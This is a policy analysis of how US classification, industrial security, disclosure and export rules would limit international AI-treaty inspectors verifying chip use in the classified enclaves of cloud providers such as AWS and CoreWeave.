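# Security clearance and classification law as barriers to treaty inspection of cloud providers

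## What inspectors would want to see and what is secret at a cloud provider

Cloud providers rent out computing power from large data centres. Several American providers, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), also run separate systems that hold classified information for the US military and intelligence agencies. The government protects this information because its release could damage national security. In recent years researchers have proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) under which inspectors would enter data centres and check what the chips inside are doing, much as nuclear inspectors check enrichment plants. No such agreement is in force. If one were, its inspectors would deal with some of the same companies, and possibly enter some of the same buildings, that hold US government secrets.

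An inspector has to confirm what AI chips are doing, and some of those chips sit in a classified enclave, the part of a provider's premises or systems that the government has approved for classified work. Even a provider that wants to cooperate cannot legally admit a foreigner there on its own authority, because the secrets inside belong to the government.

### What AI-treaty proposals ask of a data centre

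*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites that another party finds suspicious. Five would put tamper-proof cameras in the data halls, and five would require reports on how owners use their computing power. The comparison is a good guide to what inspectors would request, but it covers only technical feasibility and leaves aside legal and sovereignty problems, so it doesn't show whether a US provider could lawfully agree.

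*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme from nuclear safeguards that shows most clearly why inspectors would make these requests. A verifier has to establish that declared AI models and their outputs were produced as the owner claims, that the models pass the treaty's tests, that the owner has accounted for all use of known data centres, and that nobody is running hidden ones. Of these tasks, a classified enclave in a known data centre most hinders the accounting for use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how that accounting would work. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. All chip-hours in a hall that inspectors cannot check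 count as unexplained.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft treaty text so far. The treaty would apply to every cluster of AI chips in a party's jurisdiction with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which a single modern server rack can exceed. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would submit a register of these chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and interconnections, and would then update it at least every 90 days. Parties would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the hardware.

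Read literally, those terms also cover classified halls, and exempting the halls would be a significant concession. On the draft's own assumptions about chip speed, a hall of 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of the size it prohibits in about twelve days. The draft also gives the United States and China the leading roles in verification. For larger permitted training runs, it requires inspectors from both countries to be physically present and to approve the run in writing. A designer using this draft as a model should therefore expect Chinese officials to inspect American cloud providers, which is a harder case than inspection by an allied country.

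*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Instruments might replace human inspectors, and researchers are working on ways to monitor from outside the hall. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing, hashing and timestamping all traffic into and out of a data centre. A hash is a short code computed from data that lets someone check a later copy against it. The operator would then have to show that its declared work matches the record. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) relies on measurements of the electrical current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws.

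These methods would keep foreigners out of the room, but the measurements could still reveal secrets. If an analyst can tell from the current whether a chip is training a model, a record of the current in a military data hall would reveal something about what the military is doing. The methods are also unfinished. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to classify work by power use when a capable state is trying to deceive the verifier, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around monitoring on and beside the chip until much more research is done. An agreement reached in the next few years would therefore probably depend on inspectors entering the buildings.

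Diplomacy has not yet got as far as inspecting data centres. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on how developers manage the risks, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. The independent checks come closest to inspection, but the announcement does not provide for inspectors in data centres. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the effort needs the support of the United States and China.

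American policy has been moving towards closer ties between AI companies and the security agencies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June, in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, that a presidential memorandum called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directed agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

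### How US classification works

The basic rules still come from *Executive Order 13526*, which the Obama administration issued in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises classification across the government, and in August 2026 its director described the order as the source of the current rules, in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). A president can replace the executive order with another one, without Congress, so anyone drafting an inspection regime should check that it is still in force.

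The order sets three levels of classification, based on the harm that officials expect from a leak. Leaking Confidential information could cause damage to national security, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. Only an original classification authority may classify information in the first place. These authorities are the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials whom the president designates, and officials to whom one of these has delegated the power in writing. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak could cause.

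The official must also find that the information falls within a listed category and that the government owns it, controls it, or had someone produce it. The categories are broad. Besides military plans and intelligence activities, they include the vulnerabilities or capabilities of "systems, installations, infrastructures, projects, plans, or protection services" relating to national security, a description that easily fits a data centre serving an intelligence agency. The condition of government ownership or control limits what can be classified. The number of chips in a purely commercial hall, for example, is the provider's own business information. The provider may have good commercial reasons to hide it but cannot make it a state secret, and an official cannot classify it unless the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced.

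Most people who mark documents as classified copy the markings from an earlier document or follow a classification guide, in which an authorized official lists which elements of a subject are secret, at what level and for how long. For an inspection, the guide matters more than the executive order, because whether the chip count of a given enclave is secret depends on the guide or contract for that programme.

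The Obama administration's order limits classification in ways that would, in theory, help an inspectorate. Officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify something should leave it unclassified. They may not use classification to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. If a treaty bound the United States as domestic law, an agency that declared a hall secret to hide a breach would presumably violate the order. It is much less clear who would enforce this. People who already have authorized access may challenge a classification, with final appeals going to a government panel. In a notice giving figures for August 2026, ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals on the panel's docket, over half of them there because an agency had missed its own deadline. ISOO also announced reforms in that notice to speed up the process, but a treaty with deadlines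 in days or weeks could not rely on it.

Access is a separate matter from classification. Under the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (NISPOM, 2020) in the Code of Federal Regulations, the industrial security rules that bind companies doing classified work, an authorized person has to meet three conditions together:

- a favourable government decision that the person is eligible for access, commonly called a security clearance
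- a signed nondisclosure agreement
- a need to know the particular information for a job

Access to classified information requires a clearance, a need to know and a signed nondisclosure agreement. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no automatic right to enter another programme's server room. An international inspector would start with none of the three. The nondisclosure agreement is especially awkward because an inspector's job is to report to an international body or another government.

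Access means the "ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", whether or not the person takes that opportunity. The rules also apply to someone who has no need for the information but whom ordinary physical measures cannot stop from seeing or overhearing it. An inspector who wants only to count racks therefore legally has access if a live screen or a revealing label is in view. If the operator can cover or remove everything classified, however, a visitor who sees only bare metal cabinets may have had no access to classified information.

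### Facility clearance and the special categories

Before its people can do classified work, a company needs a facility clearance, the government's decision that a company site may have access to classified information. A company that holds one is called a cleared contractor and must follow the industrial security rules. A cognizant security agency oversees how the contractor protects the information. There are five such agencies: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of Defense delegates daily oversight to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). A large cloud provider with many government customers may deal with more than one of the five.

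A cleared contractor may show classified information only to people who meet the conditions for access, but executive agencies have more discretion. The Code of Federal Regulations expressly preserves their power to grant any individual they designate access to information under their own control, subject to other applicable laws and disclosure policies. An inspectorate that negotiates with the provider's lawyers is therefore dealing with the party that has less power to grant access.

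Some categories of information carry restrictions beyond those of the three classification levels, and each category brings in another office whose consent matters. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence that agencies divide into compartments, usually to protect a source or a method of collection. A person needs approval for each compartment and may handle the material only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building accredited for that purpose. Accreditation is an official's formal approval of a room or computer system for classified work under stated conditions. Special access programmes similarly restrict access to information about particular weapons or operations, and have their own lists of approved people.

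The Atomic Energy Act controls Restricted Data, which covers nuclear weapons and related information, so a president could not open an enclave holding it simply by amending the executive order. Foreign government information is information that another state has given the United States in confidence. The Obama administration's order presumes that disclosing it without authorization causes damage, and requires at least as much protection as the state that provided it required. If an allied air force keeps files in an American classified cloud, its government has an interest in any inspection of that cloud, and American officials would ordinarily ask that government before showing the files to anyone else.

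The Department of Defense adds its own scale for cloud computing, with four impact levels in use under its Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide. Level 2 is for information cleared for public release and other low-sensitivity material. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive enough for the law to require safeguards. Level 5 is for more sensitive unclassified information, including that in unclassified national security systems. Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. The scale does not cover Top Secret systems.

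For treaty purposes, the important boundary is between levels 5 and 6. A provider may describe a level 4 or level 5 hall as a "government" or "defense" cloud, but classification law does not keep foreign visitors out of it. Other rules, especially export controls, may well restrict their access. A negotiator who accepts "government cloud" as a reason for exclusion without asking for the level could exempt far more floor space from inspection than the secrecy rules require.

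### Where the classified computers stand

How hard an enclave is to inspect around depends a good deal on its physical arrangement. The cleanest arrangement is a separate region, which is a group of data centres that a provider runs as one unit. AWS, for example, runs its Secret Cloud in regions separate from its commercial ones. The Secret Cloud is accredited under impact level 6 and under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' rules for approving computer systems. AWS added a second secret region, Secret-West, in late 2025. The boundary between secret and ordinary computing can then be the wall of a building, and inspectors can work in the commercial regions without going near it. But whole buildings full of chips may be out of their reach.

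In mid-2026 Amazon extended this cloud to private companies with its AWS Secret Cloud for Industry. Defense contractors can now run their own classified work on Amazon's machines, connecting over private lines from their existing secure sites. The service has a provisional authorization at impact level 6 from the Defense Information Systems Agency, and each customer also goes through DCSA approval. Northrop Grumman was the first to use it. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) reported that contractors previously had to build and maintain their own systems for such work, and that the new service should cut setup time for a classified environment from months to days. Amazon also announced a framework of up to $1 billion in credits for intelligence agencies that move to its cloud.

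As a result, classified computing that used to be scattered across contractors' premises is moving into the large providers' data centres, the sites an AI treaty would list first for inspection. A single region now serves military, intelligence and civilian agencies together with private contractors, so the machines in one hall may hold information from many originators, and permission from one would not cover the others. Customers who can start up in days may also come and go faster than a register with a 90-day cycle can track.

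Restricted Data has also reached the commercial cloud. On 30 June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after the nuclear arsenal, announced a cloud built with AWS for Secret Restricted Data. NNSA (2026) described it as the first cloud environment with enterprise authorization for such data. The agency plans to use it for, among other things, its first work for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. An AI inspector would have a legitimate interest in that work, but the law on Restricted Data is the legal barrier to inspection that a president has least freedom to lift.

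Elsewhere the enclave is a room in a shared building. Some companies offer this arrangement to contractors that cannot afford their own secure site. One is Westway Services Group, whose vice-president, Donna McCarty, co-wrote an AWS blog post with Crump. An inspector may be allowed into the building's corridors but not into the secret room. Shared equipment is then a problem, because if the room and the ordinary halls use the same power supply or cooling plant, an inspector could learn something about the room from a meter reading for the whole building.

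Another arrangement would put a commercial provider's hardware and software in space already accredited for intelligence work. On 30 July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to many of the leading AI developers, announced a collaboration with Leidos, a large defense contractor. CoreWeave (2026) plans to offer its platform inside SCIF-accredited data centres, and Leidos will lead the support for accreditation. The planned services include training and fine-tuning AI models on classified systems. The companies named no site and gave no opening date, and the amount of computing will depend on federal budgets. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, observed that the constraint is clearance rather than chips.

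The CoreWeave plan is the most troublesome of these cases for a treaty because it involves large-scale training, which the proposed treaties would regulate, inside a SCIF. Most classified computing has nothing to do with frontier AI, and a verifier might accept a promise that a payroll system or an archive of satellite images is what it appears to be. A party other than the cloud company may also control the accredited space, in which case an inspectorate's agreement with the cloud company would not cover entry.

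### The site inventory

The first practical task is therefore to inventory, hall by hall, what is secret and who controls it, because "the site is classified" is too vague a description for negotiations. For each hall, the inventory needs to list the highest classification level of the information held there, any special category, the government customer, the cognizant security agency, the official who accredited the room or system, and the originator, which is the agency or foreign government that classified the information. The customer and the originator are often different. For example, a military command may use intelligence that another agency produced, in which case the command cannot authorize its disclosure.

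The table shows what the result might look like for an invented campus with four halls.

| Hall | Level and category | Government customer | Cognizant security agency | Accrediting official | Originator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unclassified, commercial | None | None | None | None |
| B | Secret, impact level 6 | Army command and two contractors | Defense | Defense officials, for the cloud and for each contractor's system | Army, other military services |
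| C | Top Secret, compartmented | Intelligence agency | Director of National Intelligence | That agency's accrediting official | Several intelligence agencies, one allied government |
| D | Secret, Restricted Data | Nuclear weapons laboratory | Energy | Energy Department official | Energy Department |

Inspectors could begin with Hall A, which raises no classification problem. Inspecting Hall B requires the consent of several offices within one department. In Hall C, an allied government must agree before anyone shows inspectors that government's information, and in Hall D the Atomic Energy Act applies. An enclave with one customer and one originator is much easier to negotiate over than a shared one of the same size, which is a reason for a provider to keep its AI chips for different agencies in different rooms where it can.

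The table is hard to fill in because its entries may themselves be secret. The location of a hall can be classified if it would reveal where an intelligence agency works. The hall's power draw indicates how much computing the agency has (Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents), and its chip count indicates this more exactly. The customer's identity may be secret even where the building is well known. These facts are not automatically classified, and for many halls some or all of them will be public. The classification guide or contract for each programme specifies which ones are secret.

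Facts that are harmless on their own can also become secret in combination. An Obama administration rule lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the ordinary standard for classification and that the items do not reveal separately. For example, three public documents might each give one fact about a building: a utility filing its power supply, a press release its type of chip, and a contract notice the intelligence agency that uses it. A treaty declaration that combined these facts would reveal the agency's computing capacity.

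Leaving the secret hall out of the declaration may not solve this, because readers can estimate its size by subtracting the declared halls' power use from the campus total. If a campus draws 100 megawatts and its declared halls account for 85, the remaining 15 suggest roughly 15,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer once offices and other equipment are counted. More accurate accounting for the declared halls also makes this estimate more accurate.

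Rival governments may already know what a provider has to keep secret. Satellites can reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, according to research cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, and the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But under the executive order, an unauthorized disclosure does not by itself declassify anything, so a provider may still be legally unable to confirm a fact that foreign analysts have known for years.

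The declaration may therefore need government review before the provider sends it. A cleared contractor that produces information it believes should be secret must protect it and pass it promptly to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. That fits within the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for a first register, but the schedule would be tight if several agencies had to review the same spreadsheet in turn. A 30-day review would also take up a third of every 90-day update period. Under need-to-know rules, there may be no employee of the provider whom every customer has authorized to see the complete list, so a government office with authority across the agencies would probably have to assemble it from parts.

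Under the order, when classified information makes up a small part of an otherwise unclassified document, officials should put it in a classified addendum whenever practicable. If the declaration took this form, the provider could declare its commercial halls openly and on time, while the government decided separately what to tell the other parties about the rest, and in how much detail. Treaty parties have also kept shared information from the public before. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1991 START I treaty on strategic nuclear weapons came with a classified agreement on exchanging site coordinates and diagrams, under which Washington and Moscow gave each other locations that they withheld from the public.

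## Getting a foreign inspector approved under the industrial security rules

Suppose a Dutch engineer wants to count the AI chips in Hall B of the invented campus, where an Army command and two contractors keep information classified up to Secret. The industrial security rules already contain a procedure for foreign visitors, and officials use it routinely. The Department of Defense and its contractors receive more than 230,000 foreign visitors a year, according to *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security*, a textbook chapter from the Defense Security Cooperation University. But the procedure is meant for people from friendly governments who come to work on American programmes, such as arms sales, so it is poorly suited to an inspector who comes to check whether the United States is keeping a treaty.

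### Whether the visit is classified

The engineer needs this procedure only for a classified visit, meaning one where she will need access to classified information or the host expects that she will. Having the opportunity to see classified information counts as access, so a walk down the corridor can make the visit classified if Hall B has a glass wall and a monitor inside faces it.

A visit is much easier to arrange if the inspector will see nothing classified. According to DSCU, a visit to a contractor's site needs no visit request when the information involved is unclassified and is either free of export controls or covered by an export licence. The provider should therefore begin by working out how much an inspector could learn with the screens off and the labels hidden.

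Even with shielding, the Code of Federal Regulations' *International security requirements* lets a contractor show foreign persons non-public government information, including unclassified information, only as its contract specifies. If the contract doesn't address such disclosure, the contractor may show them none. The number of racks that the Army rents could well be non-public government information, in which case the Army would have to amend its contract before a foreign inspector could count them.

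### The request and the three possible answers

If the chip count of Hall B is itself Secret, shielding cannot help, and the engineer's government has to sponsor her. The provider cannot apply on her behalf. Her government's embassy in Washington normally files the request at least 30 days before the visit, through an electronic system that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplies to embassies. The system passes each request to one of four visit offices, which belong to the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Army's office would handle this one. It would consult the disclosure officials responsible for the information and send its answer to the embassy. Some classified visits also need authorization from the Department of State.

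The Department of Defense's *Visits and Assignments of Foreign Nationals* (2005) requires officials to confirm several things before a visit. An official with the right authority must have approved the information for release, or an export licence or exemption must cover it. The visitor must need to know the information, and her government must have given a security assurance that vouches for her clearance and that need. The agency can then give one of three answers.

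| Answer | Reason | What the contractor may show |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The agency authorizes disclosure of specified information | That information, within the limits in the notice, once any necessary export authorization is in place |
| Denied | The agency refuses disclosure and explains why | Only information in the public domain |
| Declined | The visit does not support a US government programme, so the agency makes no decision | Information covered by an export authorization, once the contractor has notice that the visitor's government gave the security assurance |

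Under the Code of Federal Regulations, even an approved visit requires the contractor's agreement. A provider can refuse an inspection by telling the agency that it doesn't want the visitor. That rule makes sense for business meetings, but a treaty would need some other legal means of requiring the company to admit inspectors.

After a denial, the engineer can still enter the building, but the contractor can give her only public information. Read literally, this limit covers everything the contractor discloses during the visit, so an inspectorate that put commercial Hall A and secret Hall B into one request could lose useful access to both. It should file a separate request for each hall.

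A declination lets the visit go ahead without the agency's approval, but the contractor still needs written authorization from the agency with jurisdiction over the information before disclosing anything classified. An export licence can serve as that authorization, but the government has to issue the licence too, so a declination only moves the decision to another government office.

### Why the inspector also needs an export authorization

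A disclosure authorization determines whether a particular foreign government may receive particular classified information. Export law controls technical information whether or not it is classified. Showing this information to a foreign person counts as an export, even inside the United States. The rules for contractors in the Code of Federal Regulations state that disclosure authorization "does not equate with authorization for export". The two permissions also come from different offices. The Department of Defense reviews transfers for their effect on national security, but only the Departments of State and Commerce can authorize them.

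Under the Department of Defense directive, an approved visit request authorizes disclosure of the information it specifies. For a government programme, it may also serve as an exemption from export licensing, but contractors cannot use it that way for commercial programmes. If the government treats a treaty inspection as a government programme, one approval might cover both disclosure and export for Hall B. Otherwise, the provider has to apply separately for an export authorization, even after the Army has agreed.

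### Where a treaty inspectorate does not fit

US government representatives acting as official inspectors, investigators or auditors may visit a contractor's site if they show proper credentials on arrival. The cognizant security agency can also review a contractor's security without notice and examine every area and container under the contractor's control. Foreign inspectors have no comparable right, and the visit procedure suits them poorly in several ways.

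Under the procedure in the Code, a government sponsors the visitor. The 2005 directive also lets an international organization sponsor a visitor and file the request itself. An AI inspectorate could therefore do this for its inspectors in place of an embassy, at least for defense information. But the directive still requires the visitor's own government to provide the security assurance. A Dutch engineer on the inspectorate's staff would need that assurance from the Dutch government, and a government that disliked an inspector's independence could block her by refusing to give it.

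The industrial security rules give the United States almost no way to clear foreign inspectors itself. Contractors can request clearances only for their own employees and consultants. Non-citizens can receive at most a limited access authorization, and only when a specific government contract urgently requires their rare skills and no suitable American is readily available. That authorization does not cover Top Secret information, intelligence, Restricted Data or anything officials have not found releasable to the person's country.

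**Mixed nationalities.** Under the directive, a visitor may see classified information only up to the level that US policy allows to be released to the visitor's government. A team of five inspectors from five countries may therefore have five different limits. In practice, the team could discuss together only what the member with the lowest limit may know. The team's report raises the same difficulty, because bilateral security agreements restrict passing information to third parties and an inspectorate must report to all the treaty's members. Officials would therefore have to approve disclosure to every government that will read the findings, as well as to the inspectors.

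DSCU teaches that foreign representatives may visit only in support of an actual or potential US government programme. Its examples of such programmes include an "international agreement", as well as arms sales and government contracts. Once the United States had joined an AI treaty, officials could therefore reasonably treat inspections under it as support for a US programme, even though checking American compliance for the benefit of other countries does not sound like one. Before that, an inspectorate that a provider had invited on its own initiative should expect a declination.

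The need-to-know requirement also poses a difficulty. The rules define need to know by reference to a classified contract or programme, and leave the judgement to the person who will disclose the information. During an inspection, that person could be a provider's engineer, who would have to decide whether a foreign inspector needs the Army's chip count. It would be better for the government's approval to specify in advance, item by item, what the inspector needs to know.

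**Openly negotiated limits.** A contractor may not tell a foreign visitor how much access the government has authorized or what limits it has imposed. This prevents the visitor from working out where sensitive material is from what is off limits. In a treaty inspection, however, the parties agree in advance on what inspectors may see, and an inspector needs to know whether a rack is covered because the agreement allows it or because the host is hiding something. An escort who told an inspector that the approval did not extend to a room might be breaking the rule.

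The prohibition binds only the contractor, so government negotiators could write the limits into the treaty or a facility agreement, the site-specific document that sets what inspectors may see. A government official could then accompany the inspectors and answer questions about scope. The provider could also ask its cognizant security agency to waive the rule. The provider would have to explain in writing why compliance is impractical, propose alternative safeguards and say how long the waiver should last. The waiver would take effect only once the agency approved it.

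Foreign visitors may not take custody of classified material unless they are acting as official couriers for their government and the cognizant security agency authorizes the transfer. Disclosure is normally limited to what visitors see and hear, unless the approval specifically covers documents. An inspector who writes down a chip count classified Secret has created a classified document that she cannot simply carry home. The provider can lend her a locked container if the agency agrees, but remains responsible for its contents. Few inspectorates would want to leave their evidence with the company they are inspecting. The treaty would have to send notes through government channels or limit them to unclassified conclusions such as "the count matches the declaration". Even that conclusion would need review if the declaration were classified.

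A 30-day lead time is too long for a challenge inspection, and an embassy cannot amend a request to bring the dates forward. It can change the visitors' names but not the information they will discuss, so an inspector who finds an unexpected row of chips cannot have the approval widened on the spot. Recurring approvals would partly solve these problems, since each can cover repeated visits for up to about a year and the inspectorate could keep a list of approved people on it. Inspections might then work like visits abroad by American contractors, who can arrange each visit directly with the host's security office on five working days' notice once a recurring approval is in place.

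Contractors must also report any attempt to get information out of a cleared employee, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting one. Because inspectors have to question employees, a conscientious security officer might report many of their interviews as suspicious contacts unless the agency gives guidance beforehand.

### Who can say yes

Nobody at the provider can approve a foreign inspector. A cleared contractor may disclose classified information to a foreign person only if its contract specifies this and the agency with jurisdiction over the information authorizes the release in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations assigns jurisdiction by type of information. The Department of Energy has jurisdiction over Restricted Data, the National Security Agency over the material that protects government communications, and the Director of National Intelligence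 over sensitive compartmented information. Other agencies have jurisdiction over their own information, which in Hall B means the Army and any other service whose information is there.

For military information, these officials work under the National Disclosure Policy, known as NDP-1. The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) is the directive that applies it within the department. A classified annex to NDP-1 sets the highest level of information that officials may release to each country, in each category of military information. The annex only sets a ceiling and authorizes no disclosure by itself. An official has to find, case by case, that the disclosure meets five conditions, which DSCU sets out:

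- It is consistent with US foreign policy and national security objectives.
- A leak would not create an unreasonable risk to American military technology or operations.
- The recipient will protect the information to substantially the same degree as the United States does.
- The United States will gain benefits at least equal to the value of the information.
- The disclosure is limited to what its purpose requires.

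A treaty would make some of these requirements easier to meet. Joining one is good evidence that inspections serve foreign policy, and an inspector who wants a single number is asking for little information. The United States would benefit by inspecting other countries' data centres in return, so an official would have to judge whether what it learned there would be worth as much as the secrets it revealed.

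The condition on protection would be the hardest for a new inspectorate to meet, because it would need vetted staff and secure storage and communications. The interagency committee that administers the policy sends teams to check whether foreign governments and international organizations can protect American military secrets, and a good result can lead to a security agreement. American officials would therefore probably check an inspectorate's security before letting it inspect anything classified. About 72 countries already have general security agreements with the United States, but these only settle how each side will protect what it receives and do not commit either side to share anything.

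To approve Chinese inspectors, a US official would have to conclude that China would protect American military secrets about as well as the United States does. It is hard to imagine any official signing that finding. Designers of a treaty between the two countries should assume that Chinese inspectors will see nothing classified, and should focus on shielding classified material during inspections.

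If the information exceeds a country's ceiling or fails one of the conditions, it can't be disclosed without an exception. The committee can grant one. Its general members are the Departments of State and Defense, the three military departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Others, including the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, vote where they have a direct interest. The secretary of defense or the deputy secretary of defense can also grant an exception alone. The secretary of state or the deputy secretary of state can authorize such a disclosure with the consent of the department or agency responsible for the information. Even when the ceiling and all five conditions allow disclosure, the official needs the originator's approval or other proper authority to disclose. For Hall B, the quickest arrangement would be a narrow request from an ally whose ceiling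 already covers it, with the Army and the other services consenting together.

These rules affect negotiators before any inspector travels. US policy is to avoid giving foreign governments a false impression that they will receive classified military information, so a disclosure official must first authorize any proposal to a foreign government that could lead to such disclosure. An American delegation that offered access to defense enclaves during treaty talks without this authorization could breach the policy. A Navy instruction published by the Naval Education and Training Command also directs staff who receive a foreign request not to commit to hosting the visit and disclosing protected information until the responsible office has approved it.

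### Criminal penalties and the facility clearance

Three federal statutes matter most to someone who shows an inspector too much, and each carries a maximum of ten years in prison.

Section 793 of Title 18 of the US Code, part of the Espionage Act, covers information relating to the national defense, whether or not it is marked classified. It punishes people who wilfully pass such information to someone not entitled to receive it. It also punishes those entrusted with the information who, through gross negligence, let it leave its proper place or reach someone in violation of their trust. An escort's honest mistake would probably not count as gross negligence, but knowingly leaving a live screen uncovered during a foreign inspection might.

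Section 798 of the same title is narrower. It covers classified information about codes, cryptographic equipment and the interception of communications, and applies to anyone who knowingly and wilfully gives it to an unauthorized person. A data hall serving a signals intelligence agency could contain much of this information, including details of the encryption devices on its network links.

Section 783 of Title 50 forbids government employees to give classified information to someone they know or have reason to believe is an agent or representative of a foreign government. It does not cover the staff of an ordinary private company, so the Army official at the inspection is at greater risk of prosecution than the provider's technician. It also forbids foreign representatives to knowingly receive the information, so an inspector seconded from a government could commit an offence by accepting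 it. It is less clear whether an international inspectorate's own employee represents a foreign government.

All three statutes allow authorized disclosures. Section 793 depends on whether the recipient is entitled to the information, section 798 depends on whether the recipient is authorized, and section 783 exempts disclosures that the president or the head of the agency has specifically authorized. An inspection with the right approvals is therefore not a crime. An employee could still break the law by going beyond those approvals, for example by letting an inspector into a room they don't cover.

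Losing its facility clearance is probably the more realistic worry for the provider. If an inspector may have seen classified information without authority, the provider must begin an inquiry immediately and, if the inquiry confirms a loss or suspected compromise, report promptly to its cognizant security agency. The final report names those responsible and describes any disciplinary action. The agency can then invalidate the clearance, which bars the provider from bidding for or receiving new classified contracts. Existing work can continue if the government customer agrees. If the provider is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, the agency can also revoke the clearance, and the provider must then return all its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. Revoking a cloud provider's clearance could affect every agency and contractor with data in the region.

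One accidental glimpse would not normally show that a company is unable or unwilling to protect secrets. But these rules punish a provider for showing too much and never for showing too little, so its lawyers will advise covering anything doubtful. An inspectorate should expect this caution even from an honest host, and should press for written government instructions stating exactly what the provider may reveal.

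### Resident inspectors and monitoring devices

Some proposals would keep inspectors at a data centre permanently or leave instruments there. The industrial security rules allow extended classified visits by foreign nationals only when a contract or government agreement makes them essential, and a treaty would probably meet that test. The provider would notify its cognizant security agency in advance. It would usually also need a technology control plan, which sets out the badges, escorts and separate work areas that keep foreign visitors away from information they are not allowed to access.

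A longer stay also raises the question of foreign ownership, control or influence, which can lead to a company losing its facility clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company is under foreign influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on classified contracts. This power can be indirect, and can come from a contract or other means as well as from owning shares.

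Inspectors who only watch and count do not have that kind of power, so their presence alone should not put a provider under foreign influence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors more power, because American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve larger permitted training runs in writing. If such a run formed part of a classified contract, a Chinese official could stop the contractor from performing it, which comes very close to the regulation's definition of foreign influence. It would be safer for the inspectors to report to the US government, which would decide whether to permit the run. The provider would then take its orders from the US government, although the cognizant security agency might still look at who was really deciding.

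The same distinction between access and influence applies to devices. A camera or traffic recorder gives its owner no power over the company's operations, but it may give the owner access to classified information if it can capture any. A device that lets a foreign inspectorate slow down or switch off chips gives it power over operations, so it also raises the question of influence. Nationality matters in both cases because the agency considers a foreign government's record of espionage against the United States and its security agreements with the US government.

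A company found to be under foreign influence can keep its clearance while it negotiates safeguards in good faith, provided there is no sign that classified information is at risk. Where the influence does not come from ownership, the safeguards can include changing the agreement that creates it, or physically or organizationally separating the unit that does classified work. A provider whose secret regions are already separate has already done part of this separation. The provider would still be wise to show its cognizant security agency the inspectorate's terms before signing them.

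### What the rules actually forbid

Under US law, a cloud provider acting alone cannot admit a foreign inspector to a classified enclave if entry would give the inspector access to classified information. The provider cannot authorize the disclosure, sponsor the visitor or waive the rules for itself, even if it has signed a contract with an inspectorate.

Government agencies, by contrast, keep their authority to show information under their control to people they choose. Executive orders, the Atomic Energy Act and disclosure policies such as NDP-1 limit that authority, but many of the limits are policies that the executive branch wrote and can change. If the Army, the other services and the export authorities agreed, they could let the Dutch engineer count the chips in Hall B under current law.

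Halls C and D would also need the consent of their own originators. American nuclear regulations already include a rule for admitting international inspectors.

Even if every office is willing, where classified access rests on an international agreement, the contractor must wait until the participating governments have signed it and officials have set the disclosure guidance and security arrangements. A trial inspection before an AI treaty would therefore need either its own small agreement or an ordinary approved visit. Amending the industrial security rules could remove some awkward requirements, such as the ban on telling visitors their limits. The office to approach about the defense procedures would be the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), which develops the policy on official foreign visits to the department and its cleared contractors, according to its *Foreign National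 Visits and Assignments Program*.

All of these approvals are discretionary, which is the harder problem for a treaty. Officials decide case by case, and a later administration can refuse what an earlier one allowed. A country that opened its own data centres in exchange would depend on a series of American permissions, and officials could withhold any of them when that country most wanted to inspect.

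## Admitting inspectors to an accredited intelligence facility

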